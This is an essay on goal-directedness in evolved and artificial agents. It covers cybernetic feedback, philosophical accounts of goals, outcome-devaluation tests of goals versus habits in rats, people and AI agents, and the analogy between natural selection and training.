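# Goal-directedness in evolved and artificial agents

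## What it means to pursue a goal

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that tends towards some end state and adjusts when conditions change. After years at sea, a salmon swims back to the stream where it hatched, finding a way round weirs and fallen trees. A routing program plans a delivery van's path from depot to customer, and plans another if a road closes. In both cases, an observer who knows the end state can predict much of what happens next without knowing anything about nerves or code. Engineers, biologists and philosophers have long disputed whether the fish and the program pursue goals in the same sense. The answer matters because people who expect artificial agents to compete or cooperate often reason from what animals do.

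The salmon's homing evolved through natural selection. Individuals in a population differ, parents pass some of the differences to their offspring, and individuals whose traits help them leave more surviving young contribute more copies of their genes to the next generation. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, called this differential reproduction, a mechanistic process that nevertheless accounts for the end-directed structures of living things. No step in the process requires foresight. Salmon that homed presumably left more young than salmon that strayed, so homing spread.

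The phrase "the salmon's goal" can mean several things. It can mean reproductive success, which is the shaping criterion, or what the process that produced the fish rewarded or retained. The fish may also have a represented goal, an inner state that stands for its home stream and helps steer it there, perhaps a memory of the stream's smell. And a biologist who says the fish is trying to get home has attributed a goal to it, because doing so predicts where it will turn up.

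### Feedback

The modern debate grew out of a wartime engineering problem. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then turned to purpose in general. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) looked only at an object's inputs and outputs and deliberately left its inner workings aside.

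"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) separates passive behaviour, in which all the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone, from active behaviour, which it divides into random and purposeful. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A clock's behaviour is not purposeful, although its maker had a purpose, because its movement is not directed towards any final condition. A gun's behaviour is not purposeful either, because someone may use it to hit a target, but hitting the target is not part of how the gun works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does behave purposefully, because it uses signals from the target to detect and correct errors in its course, a process engineers call negative feedback.

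A machine that overcorrects as it follows a moving light will overshoot, overcorrect the other way, and swing wider until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth. They held that machines and organisms show the same broad classes of behaviour, and that no one had yet found a qualitative difference that required separate methods of study.

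Three cases test this account and its rivals: a thermostat, a marble that rolls to rest at the bottom of a bowl, and a salmon whose home stream dried up while it was at sea. The thermostat passes easily, since it compares the room with a set temperature and switches the boiler accordingly. The marble probably fails, as it should, because it supplies no energy of its own. The salmon is harder to classify, because it heads for its stream as it always would have, and most people would still say that the stream is its goal. But a stream that no longer exists sends no signals, and *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) argues that this difficulty undermines any definition based on feedback alone. Rosenblueth and colleagues required signals from the goal only "at some time", and the fish did receive some years earlier, as a hatchling. Something inside the fish must have carried those signals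 forward, but their method left out what happens inside the fish.

### Plasticity and persistence

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, also looked for a test that an outside observer could apply. On his account, as described in Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*, a system's behaviour is plastic if it can reach the goal state by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts, within limits, to anything that might prevent that state. The standard example is the water content of mammalian blood, which stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it into the blood at rates that change when the concentration drifts.

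A marble in a bowl also passes this test, because it reaches the bottom from any point on the rim and rolls back if someone nudges it. Nagel saw that nearly every process that settles into equilibrium would count, so he added the condition that the variables governing the system must be independent of one another. Bedau considers successive readings of this condition and finds a counterexample to each. If it requires two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the length of the band while gravity pulls on the bob. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a steel bob above a magnet qualifies. If those forces must also act in coordination, the kidneys and muscles no longer qualify, since each responds only to the blood. Nagel's last version required the system's own organisation to produce the balance between disturbance and correction,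 as in a steam engine, where the governor regulates nothing once someone unhitches it. But the marble meets this condition too, since it stops returning to the bottom if the bowl is shattered.

Bedau argues that attempts to define goal-directedness fail because they make no reference to value. Okasha gives a different explanation, which is more useful for comparing agents. Any behaviour is compatible with many goals, so describing a system's behaviour is not enough to identify which goal it has.

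### Programs and representations

If behaviour underdetermines the goal, the obvious next step is to look inside the system. Biologists had a separate reason to do so. They wanted to write that a turtle comes ashore to lay her eggs without implying that the future egg-laying causes her to come ashore. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested calling end-directed systems "teleonomic", a word meant to avoid that implication, though Hennig (2011) notes that he did so only in passing. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, strictly defined a teleonomic process as one that owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program.

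Mayr defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. The program is material and exists before the process starts, so no future event has to cause a present one. In a closed program, such as most insect instincts, the DNA holds the complete instructions. An open program can incorporate information from experience. A gosling inherits the tendency to follow a parent, and learns after hatching which object to follow. Salmon homing presumably works the same way, since each fish must learn its own stream, and the program keeps running after the stream has gone dry. The marble's motion is instead like the fall of a stone or the cooling of iron. Mayr called such processes "teleomatic", meaning that natural laws bring them to an endpoint that is not encoded in them.

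Mayr was less settled about machines. In a passage from his 1988 book that Junger transcribed in *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr* (1993), he complained that the feedback theorists had missed the main point. He argued that the person who sets the thermostat determines the temperature of the house, and the naval officer who releases the torpedo determines which ship it heads for, while feedback only improves the precision. In 1992 he demoted human artefacts to mere analogues of teleonomic systems. But his example was loaded dice, which have no program, and in the same essay he treated biological and computer programs as strictly equivalent and a program's origin as irrelevant to its definition. By those criteria, the van's routing program qualifies as teleonomic about as well as the salmon does.

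The genetic program is the weak point in Mayr's account. Okasha objects that gene activity often depends on triggers in the environment, so the genome is a poor match for a fixed set of instructions that starts the process. He suggests keeping Mayr's appeal to inner causes but replacing the program with a representation. An agent can have an inner state that stands for the goal, compare it with its present state, and act to reduce the difference. The representation need not be conscious, and what it represents may no longer exist. A salmon can represent a stream that has dried up, just as a map can show a bridge that has since collapsed. The marble represents nothing, while the thermostat is a borderline case, since its dial position stands for a temperature and helps switch on the boiler, but the thermostat can do nothing else.

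This account seems the most promising, but it is hard to apply because impressive behaviour is poor evidence of a representation. After what looks like a careful survey of the ground, *Portia* spiders make long detours round obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. Okasha cites experiments indicating that the spider follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view rather than planning. Psychologists therefore use stricter tests, such as lowering the value of an outcome and watching whether the animal still works for it.

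### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett started instead with the observer. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its moves. Using the physical stance, the player would trace the energy through the circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. Using the design stance, the player would follow the program's instructions, but the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to do this. Using the intentional stance, the player assumes that the machine will make the most rational move, given the goal of winning, the rules, and the information it has. This prediction fails wherever the program has a flaw, and if someone has flooded the machine, the player has to return to the physical stance.

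Natural selection gives some reason to do the same with organisms. Dennett argued that an observer of evolved creatures on a distant planet could work out what they need to survive and reproduce, ascribe the matching desires and beliefs to them, and make useful predictions. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further, holding that any system for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions is a believer in the fullest sense. He applied the strategy to thermostats and to clams, which on this view keep their shells shut until they are sure that the danger has passed. He also applied it to lightning, which an electrician had told him "always wants to find the best way to ground".

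Goals are easy to attribute. An observer can account for a salmon's behavior in a dry year by ascribing to it an out-of-date belief about its stream, but can also correctly predict where a marble will go by saying that it "wants" to be at the bottom of the bowl. A successful attribution therefore proves little unless it explains something that a simpler description cannot. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a suitable condition, which is that the attribution should unify cases that no single mechanism covers. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers all and only those episodes, but "it wants food" unifies them. Saying that a thermostat wants something adds nothing, because one mechanism already covers every case.

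The course page *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett also raises a harder objection to his own view. Beings with a complete command of physics could predict a day's trading on Wall Street particle by particle without ascribing a belief to anybody, which suggests that the brokers' beliefs might exist only in the mind of the observer. Dennett maintained that belief is perfectly objective, but that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can discern it. Critics may well object that this makes belief both independent of the observer and dependent on one. The dispute hardly matters for predicting what an agent will do, but explaining what is going on inside the agent takes more than an attribution that predicts its behavior.

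### Goal talk in biology

Part of the difficulty is that biologists use the word "goal" in different debates, of which Okasha distinguishes three. The debate over teleonomy covers migration, temperature regulation, and the growth of a tadpole into a frog. Students of animal cognition use the word more narrowly, for behaviour that comes from something like beliefs and desires. Their standard example of behaviour that does not qualify is an insect flying towards a light. Evolutionary biologists treat organisms as if they were agents trying to maximise their fitness. They may write that worker honeybees eat the eggs of other workers because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. The bees have no such desire, and the wording is a way of giving the evolutionary explanation for egg-eating.

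Even within the teleonomy debate, Okasha doubts that "goal-directed" picks out a natural kind, a class whose members share an underlying nature, as samples of gold do. First, biologists seldom use the term. Of the 14,105 articles he found with "goal-directed" or "goal-directedness" in the title, abstract or keywords, only 198 appeared in biology journals. Second, the processes have very different explanations. How a salamander regrows a limb does not explain how a salmon finds its stream. Third, psychologists have evidence that people see purpose where there is none from an early age, so the processes may seem to belong together only because of how people think. Okasha leaves open one way to defend the category, which is to show that the processes share some feature of their inner mechanisms, most plausibly a representation of the goal.

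He is less critical of the other two uses. Some animals probably do act on inner representations, since humans do and share ancestry and similar nervous systems with them. Treating organisms as fitness-maximisers is a useful fiction, but it presupposes what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that all of an organism's traits contribute to the same end. This condition sometimes fails. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry genes on the X chromosome that kill sperm bearing a Y, which spreads those genes but destroys much of the fly's sperm. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, which benefits the fluke. A biologist who treats either insect as a single agent with a single goal will misunderstand its behaviour or traits.

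### Function and goal

The function of a trait is the effect for which selection retained it, and this can differ from the goal of a behaviour. A stag's antlers have a function but no goal, because antlers do not do anything in the way that a migrating bird does. Where a behaviour has both, they usually coincide. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright argued that freshwater plankton that move up and down each day are an exception. He took experiments with artificial lights to show that the plankton's goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, while the function of the movement is to secure a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha replies that oxygen is an unlikely explanation, and that the leading hypothesis is that the movement protects the plankton from predators. The distinction still holds, because the plankton track light but benefit from something that is only correlated with it.

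Okasha adds that if reaching a goal causes some further benefit, reaching the goal is itself advantageous and can be called the behaviour's function as much as the benefit can. Goal and function therefore clearly differ only when the goal and the benefit are merely correlated. In a tank with lamps and no predators, for example, the plankton would presumably still follow the light, although it would no longer benefit them. The function explains why such plankton exist, but predicting where they will swim under the lamps requires knowing their goal.

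### Where an artificial agent gets its objective

Programmers can write an objective into the code. A routing program may assign each road a travel time in minutes and search for the route with the lowest total. If the programmers replace travel time with litres of fuel, the program may choose a different route.

In reinforcement learning, programmers write a rule for awarding a number, the reward, and leave the behaviour to training. The agent starts with a more or less random policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation. It acts, the situation changes, some reward arrives, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. What the algorithm tries to increase is usually a sum over time in which later rewards count for less:

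r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step counts as 8.1. Reward has roughly the place here that reproductive success has in evolution, since it decides which behaviour persists. It does not follow that the trained agent represents reward. Engineers can switch the reward off after training, and the policy will go on choosing actions as before.

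Language models first learn to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The training algorithm shifts the model's numerical weights, often billions of them, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a very large body of text. Developers usually then train the model on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

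A user can give a language-model agent an objective in a sentence. Such an agent is a language model running in a loop where it observes, acts and sees the results. When the user puts "Find the cheapest train to Leeds" in the prompt, the text that the model receives, the agent begins to search timetables. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights. Unlike a salmon, the same model can be given a different objective a moment later with another sentence.

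"Programmed" therefore fits a chess program much better than a language model. In a classic chess program, somebody wrote the rules, the definition of checkmate and a formula for scoring positions, and a reader can find those lines in the code. That comes close to what Mayr meant by a program, which contains both the goal and the instructions for reaching it. Many newer engines learn their scoring from examples or from play, but the definition of a win is still in the code. The programmers of a language model wrote the training procedure and the arithmetic of the network. They wrote no line that makes it look for cheap trains when someone asks. Its disposition to do so lies in weights that nobody chose individually. Its developers have to test the model to find out what it will aim at, much as biologists test an animal.

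Any agent that seems to pursue a goal, living or artificial, thus raises three questions, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. What shaped the agent? This is a matter of history: which traits left more descendants, which outputs earned reward or lowered the loss, or what a programmer wrote.
2. What does the agent represent? Here the evidence has to come from its inner states, or from experiments that change an outcome and show whether the action changes with it.
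3. What does attributing a goal to the agent predict? The attribution has to forecast behaviour in new conditions, and do it better than a simple rule such as "swims towards light".

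## The rat and the lever, a test that separates goals from habits

A hungry rat in a training cage presses a lever that releases food pellets, and before long it presses steadily. The rat may press because it wants food and knows that pressing produces it. A simpler explanation is that the pellets have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the sight of the lever now triggers the press whatever the result. Both explanations predict the same behaviour while the food is still worth having, so watching the rat press can't show which is right. In outcome devaluation, a test from animal psychology, researchers make the food worthless to the rat and check whether it stops pressing.

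### Spoiling the food

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the test for rats, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes how it usually runs. Experimenters first train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, they then make the pellets less appealing to the rat, either by letting it eat until it wants no more or by following the meal with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They return the rat to the lever and count its presses without delivering any food. If the rat presses less than it would for food it still likes, its pressing depended on the food's value to it. If it presses just as much, psychologists call the pressing a habit.

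Experimenters must withhold food while they count lever presses. If the lever still delivered spoiled pellets, a rat acting purely from habit would gradually learn to stop pressing, and the experimenters would be measuring new learning. With no food coming, a rat has reason to press less from the start only if it combines two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. Every rat eventually stops pressing a lever that yields nothing, so experimenters compare pressing for spoiled food with pressing for good food.

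Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then paired the pellets with illness. The rats then pressed less. A year later, Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after he paired the pellets with illness, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose pellets he had not paired with illness. Longer training seemed to have turned an action aimed at food into a habit.

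Even in rats, habit formation depends on more than the amount of training. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the contrary result in a paper titled *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, animals that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less if they had just drunk some, though individual rats changed in different directions as training went on. Habits can also form very fast. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, a lever slid into the cage at the start of every trial, which gave the 13 rats a clear cue. They adjusted to devaluation after one session but no longer did so after six. De Wit and colleagues add that rats stay goal-directed for longer if they can choose between responses,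 and form habits more readily if food becomes available after intervals of time than if it depends on the number of presses.

### Two conditions for acting on a goal

Dickinson defines goal-directed action more strictly than this report has so far. The animal must respond both to the outcome's current value to it and to the causal link between the action and the outcome. These two conditions come close to requiring a desire and a belief, as in the narrower use of "goal" that Okasha distinguishes.

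Devaluation tests the first condition directly but the second only indirectly, since a rat that didn't connect pressing with pellets would have no reason to press less when the pellets lost their value. Psychologists therefore have a separate test, contingency degradation, which leaves the food unchanged but breaks the link between pressing and getting it. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which responding now prevents a reward. A rat should then stop pressing if it was doing so to get food, but continue if it was pressing out of habit.

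The second condition may be too strict. An animal might picture the food, expect it to follow a press, and press for that reason, without understanding the difference between causing something and merely coming before it. People make this mistake too. Someone who keeps pushing a disconnected button at a pedestrian crossing is wrong about what the button does, but still pushes it because they want to cross the road. It seems better to treat sensitivity to the causal link as a measure of how good an agent's knowledge is. Whether the agent has a goal depends more on the first condition.

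### Stored values and computed values

Reinforcement learning makes the difference between a goal and a habit precise. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) defines a model-based algorithm as one that chooses actions using an internal model of where each action leads and how much reward each situation brings. A model-free algorithm has no model of where actions lead. It learns from experience how much reward tends to follow each action, then looks up these stored estimates when it has to choose. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that goal-directed control in animals is model-based and habitual control model-free.

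Suppose a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat, and that each press so far has produced one. A model-free learner starts with a stored value Q of 0 for pressing and corrects it after every press:

Q ← Q + η(r − Q)

where r is the reward that arrived and η, the learning rate, sets how far each surprise moves the estimate. (The full rule also counts rewards further in the future, which this example leaves out.) With η at 0.1, Q is 0.1 after the first pellet, 0.65 after the tenth and 0.99 after the fiftieth, so it soon reaches 1.0 for practical purposes. A model-based learner stores the parts separately. It may allow for the odd failure and put the chance of a pellet at 0.9, which makes a press worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Both learners press, as long as the alternative, say grooming, is worth only 0.2.

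The experimenter then makes the rat ill, which lowers the pellet's value to −0.5. The model-based learner multiplies again, gets 0.9 × −0.5 = −0.45, and grooms instead. The model-free learner still has a stored value of 1.0 for pressing, because it has not pressed since the pellet lost its value. It starts pressing immediately. Each time it finds the tray empty, its stored value for pressing falls by 10%, and grooming becomes the better option only after the sixteenth press.

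A learner might put up with this because looking up a stored value is quick, while working through a model takes time, and far more of it when there are many situations to consider. Daw, Niv and Dayan explained the effect of training in terms of reliability. Early on, stored values rest on only a few experiences, so the model is more reliable. After long training in a stable environment, the stored values are good enough. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) reports brain evidence for separate systems. If experimenters disrupt the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, rats continue to adjust to devaluation.

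An agent can also use a method between habit and planning, in which it stores predictions of which situations will follow and keeps the value of those situations separate. Carvalho and colleagues call this the successor representation. In the example, the agent would store 0.9 for "a pellet will be in the tray" and multiply it by the pellet's current value, which gives −0.45 without simulating the future. It therefore passes the devaluation test, as Mugan and colleagues point out, but it adapts slowly if the lever starts to lead somewhere else, because its stored predictions are then wrong. So an animal that passes the test has used information about the outcome, but it may not have planned.

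### Five attempts to create a habit in people

People pass the basic test. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes an experiment in which volunteers received a moderate amount of training on two actions, each of which earned a different food. They then ate one of the foods until they wanted no more, and afterward they chose the action for that food less often.

It is much less clear whether long training makes people stop adjusting, as it did Adams's rats. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) reported that it does in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*. Their 31 participants saw abstract patterns on a screen and pressed keys to earn M&Ms or corn chips. Sixteen trained on one day and 15 over three days. All of them then ate their fill of one snack and returned to the keys. The three-day group pressed more for the unwanted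 snack than the one-day group did.

For some years this was the only experiment to show habits in people growing with practice. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the effect, the last two times by copying Tricomi's procedure.

| What participants did | Participants | Training compared | Result after devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Responses fell 74% for the disconnected shock and 2% for the live one, with no reliable difference between groups |
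| Pressed pedals to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Responses fell 79% for the removed noise, with no steady trend across groups |
| Pressed keys for coins, some of which then lost their value | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | Participants favoured valuable coins equally after either amount of training |
| Pressed keys for snacks, in New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Both groups favoured the snack they still wanted |
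| Pressed keys for snacks, in Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Both groups favoured the snack they still wanted |

The noise experiment came closest to an effect (p = 0.062), but people with 96 trials per cue adjusted, if anything, slightly better than people with 48, whereas longer training should have made them worse if it built habits. In each of the last three experiments, the data were about four times as likely if training length made no difference as if it did.

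These failures don't prove that overtraining has no effect on people. Tricomi's volunteers lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have stressed them, and stress may weaken goal-directed control. De Wit's teams also reminded participants every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack, while Tricomi's heard this only on the first day. A few days of training may be too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. Moving the task out of the laboratory seems to help habits form. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports that habits grew with training in a phone app game. But the more engaged players stayed goal-directed more often, despite more practice and more rewards.

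The tests may also be at fault. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that a weak devaluation can make a goal-directed action look like a habit. A person who still wants another crisp has a reason to press for one. Rats raise a similar problem, because they largely learn what a food is worth to them in a new state by eating it in that state. Contingency degradation does not solve the problem, since Molinero and colleagues found that it also fails to detect habits in people. Another option is to look for hesitation instead of mistakes. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (2026) compares how much people slow down when changing a heavily practised response with how much they slow down when changing a less practised one.

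This evidence supports the claim that people act from goals, at least in short and simple tasks. In all five of de Wit's experiments, participants responded less for outcomes they no longer wanted, and training of up to 11,000 presses on average did not measurably change this. But people also made some responses for worthless outcomes, especially in the snack experiments, and conditions outside the laboratory favor habit more. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale. Habit strength made no such difference in a meeting room.

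Failure on the test is also hard to interpret. Someone who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have strong habits or weak goal-directed control, and the behaviour looks the same either way. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to fail, which once suggested that their habits were too strong. De Wit and colleagues lean towards weak goal-directed control as the explanation, partly because in one task the patients who knew less about which response earned which outcome also failed more.

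The match with reinforcement learning is only half convincing in people. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) found that people who learn in a model-based way adjust better to devaluation, as did other studies that de Wit and colleagues review. Model-free learning should then predict habits, but in those studies it did not. The phone-app study linked model-free learning to staying goal-directed, though only in an exploratory analysis, and found no link for model-based learning. Model-free learning looks like a poor description of human habit, though model-based learning may be a decent description of goal-directed control.

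### The test applied to machines

A simple model-free program that stores one number per action will keep pressing a simulated lever after its programmers set the pellet's reward to zero, as long as it cannot learn from further presses. The stored number does not represent the pellet, so changing the pellet's reward does not change the number.

But "model-free" describes how an agent was trained, and a large neural network trained this way may still learn to plan. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by model-free training. They could read from its internal activity, square by square, which way the agent was going to move and push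 the boxes. When they changed that activity to encode a different route, the agent tended to take the new route, which shows that the plans helped cause the moves. The plans also appeared at about the stage of training when the agent began to benefit from extra computing time.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network builds paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and withdraws a path that runs into an obstacle. The connections that extend a path encode how each move changes a position, so they amount to part of a world model, which a model-free agent supposedly lacks.

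Such an agent could still fail a devaluation test. A trained policy doesn't need reward to keep running, and the Sokoban screen doesn't show whether moving the boxes is still rewarded, so the agent would presumably keep planning routes to an outcome that no longer has any value. A rat's hunger or nausea, by contrast, affects its choice when it acts. A fair test of a machine therefore needs an outcome whose current value the machine can detect. Such a test would show whether a machine that can plan can also reconsider its goal.

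Language-model agents can easily detect that an outcome has been devalued, because someone can tell them. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology*, propose a devaluation experiment for these agents. The agent would first learn by trial and error which responses to cues earn rewards, with one copy trained briefly and an identical copy trained at length. The experimenters would then devalue an outcome, either by telling the agent that it is now worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without comment. The second method is roughly what happens to a rat that eats spoiled pellets in its home cage. The final test would give no feedback. There is some reason to expect goal-directed behaviour, since GPT-3, an early language model, showed signs of planning with a model of actions and outcomes in a text-based choice task.

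Schulz and Scheuber argue that the agent's behaviour would reveal little about whether it acts from a goal or a habit. Devaluation tasks are so simple that an agent can solve them in many ways. Language models have also read a great deal about habits, so a heavily trained copy that kept responding might have acquired a habit, or might be reproducing the behaviour its training text describes in heavily trained creatures. One check is to describe the training history to a copy that never went through it and see whether that copy behaves the same way. A failure would be as ambiguous as it is in people, or in a language model that goes out of its way to collect a useless key.

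Schulz and Scheuber propose silencing the pathway inside the network that leads from cue to response. If an overgrown habit caused the agent's failure to adjust to devaluation, it should start adjusting again. If its knowledge of outcomes was weak to begin with, silencing the pathway should not help. The agent sees the same text whether or not the pathway is silenced, so what it has read about habits cannot explain a difference in its behavior. The method requires a network in which the habit pathway can be separated from the knowledge of outcomes, and they concede that this is rarely possible in current architectures.

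Researchers can build the separation between goals and habits into an agent. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated people, driven by a language model, habits drawn from a list of 571. The system scores each possible action by a weighted sum of how well it serves the goal and how strong a habit it is, and stress shifts the weight towards habit. Suppose the goal has a weight of 0.8 and habit 0.2. An action that serves the goal perfectly but isn't habitual scores 0.8, and a useless habit of strength 0.9 scores 0.18. If stress halves the goal's weight to 0.4, habit's weight rises to 0.6, and the habit scores higher, 0.54 to 0.4. This makes the characters more lifelike, but since the designers supplied the habits, it is no evidence that language models form habits of their own.

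Schulz and Scheuber say that nobody has yet run the experiment they propose. The closest study is an earlier one by Schulz, which examined the causal link between action and reward. It used pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. In all sixteen pairs, that copy later learned a new task faster. The causal link had evidently changed the network in some way, but the study did not devalue anything, so it cannot show whether either copy was acting for the sake of the reward.

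## People shaped by natural selection and a game-playing agent shaped by reward

If a rat stops pressing a lever for food pellets after learning to associate them with illness, it was pressing to get the food. Its appetite evolved because ancestors that ate well had more offspring, but devaluation experiments like this one provide no evidence that the rat represents having offspring. People show the same gap between what shaped an agent and what it aims at, and researchers have reproduced it in a small program that plays a video game. Several writers on AI risk treat the human case as evidence about what trained machines will aim at. Their critics reply that natural selection and training are too different to support that inference.

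### Sweet food and contraception

Sweetness was a good guide to energy when the sweetest things people could find were ripe fruit and honey. In an essay on Read the Sequences, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes human taste buds as fitted to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, though people now use them in a world of cheap chocolate and constant advertising. He takes the general point from the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, who called organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce, and organisms do whatever their adaptations produce in their present situation. A fitness-maximiser would instead do whatever left the most descendants, so it would lose its taste for sugar as soon as eating sugar reduced that number.

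The two kinds of organism behave alike while their environment stays much as it was. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) describe a case where it changed. Mating with close relatives tends to produce less healthy children, so selection favoured people who avoided it. People cannot perceive relatedness directly, but among foragers, growing up together from infancy was a reliable sign of kinship, and the human mind appears to use this sign to dampen sexual interest. The kibbutzim, Israel's collective farms, raised unrelated children together in small groups from early childhood. These children later showed no sexual interest in one another, although they would have been suitable partners whom a fitness-maximiser would have had no reason to reject.

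Contraception is the most familiar example, and it resembles the contingency degradation test for rats. A couple who use the pill know they have broken the link between sex and children, and they keep having sex. They evidently want sex for something other than children, whatever made the desire spread. Ignorance cannot explain their behaviour, though it might explain why someone eats too much chocolate. Discover magazine adds vows of celibacy and the adoption of unrelated children, and calls much of human behaviour a recipe for "genetic suicide". That goes too far, since people also use contraception to choose when to have children, and they may leave more descendants by timing births well.

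Tooby and Cosmides think that people get taken for fitness-maximisers because natural selection and some brain mechanisms both look goal-directed. Selection resembles the pursuit of a goal because it works by feedback, with designs that leave more copies becoming more common. Some mechanisms in the brain really do pursue represented goals. Merging the two leads people to conclude, mistakenly, that organisms strive for what selection favours. An animal receives its genes at conception, and selection can only have fitted those genes to conditions that earlier generations met. Its brain can represent and pursue a goal such as being warm or having eaten without representing the effect on its number of descendants.

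Natural selection is also too slow to have adapted people to chocolate. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, estimate that even relatively simple changes can take tens of thousands of years, and that humans spent well over 99 per cent of their evolutionary history as hunter-gatherers. A mismatch between evolved traits and present conditions need not be harmful, since the sense of balance that evolved for walking on two legs, for example, also lets people surf.

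Tooby and Cosmides define the environment an adaptation fits as a statistical composite of ancestral conditions, not a single place or period. Each condition is weighted by how often it occurred and how much it affected reproduction, so a condition that never occurred, such as a nursery full of unrelated infants, has no weight.

### When people act as if they maximised fitness

Human behavioural ecologists study how behaviour varies with circumstances, and whether the variation helps people leave descendants. Tooby and Cosmides quote two strong statements of the view they oppose. Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the variety of social systems within a species comes from applying one rule, such as rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible, in different surroundings. Austin Hughes argued in 1987 that any biological explanation of widespread current behaviour must appeal to how it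 contributes to fitness now. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) called this approach the study of adaptiveness and contrasted it with the study of adaptations, which examines what selection built and for what function.

The behavioural ecologists have good evidence from traditional societies. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* describes !Kung mothers in the Kalahari Desert who carry their children for longer where predators are common, which postpones the next conception. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) used parish registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern healthcare, and reported a trade-off between how many children a woman bore and how well those children survived and reproduced. Where the trade-off is steep enough, a woman who stops early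 can end up with more grandchildren than one who doesn't. The Royal Society's *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* reports that in traditional populations, behaviour that brings wealth and status usually also brings more descendants.

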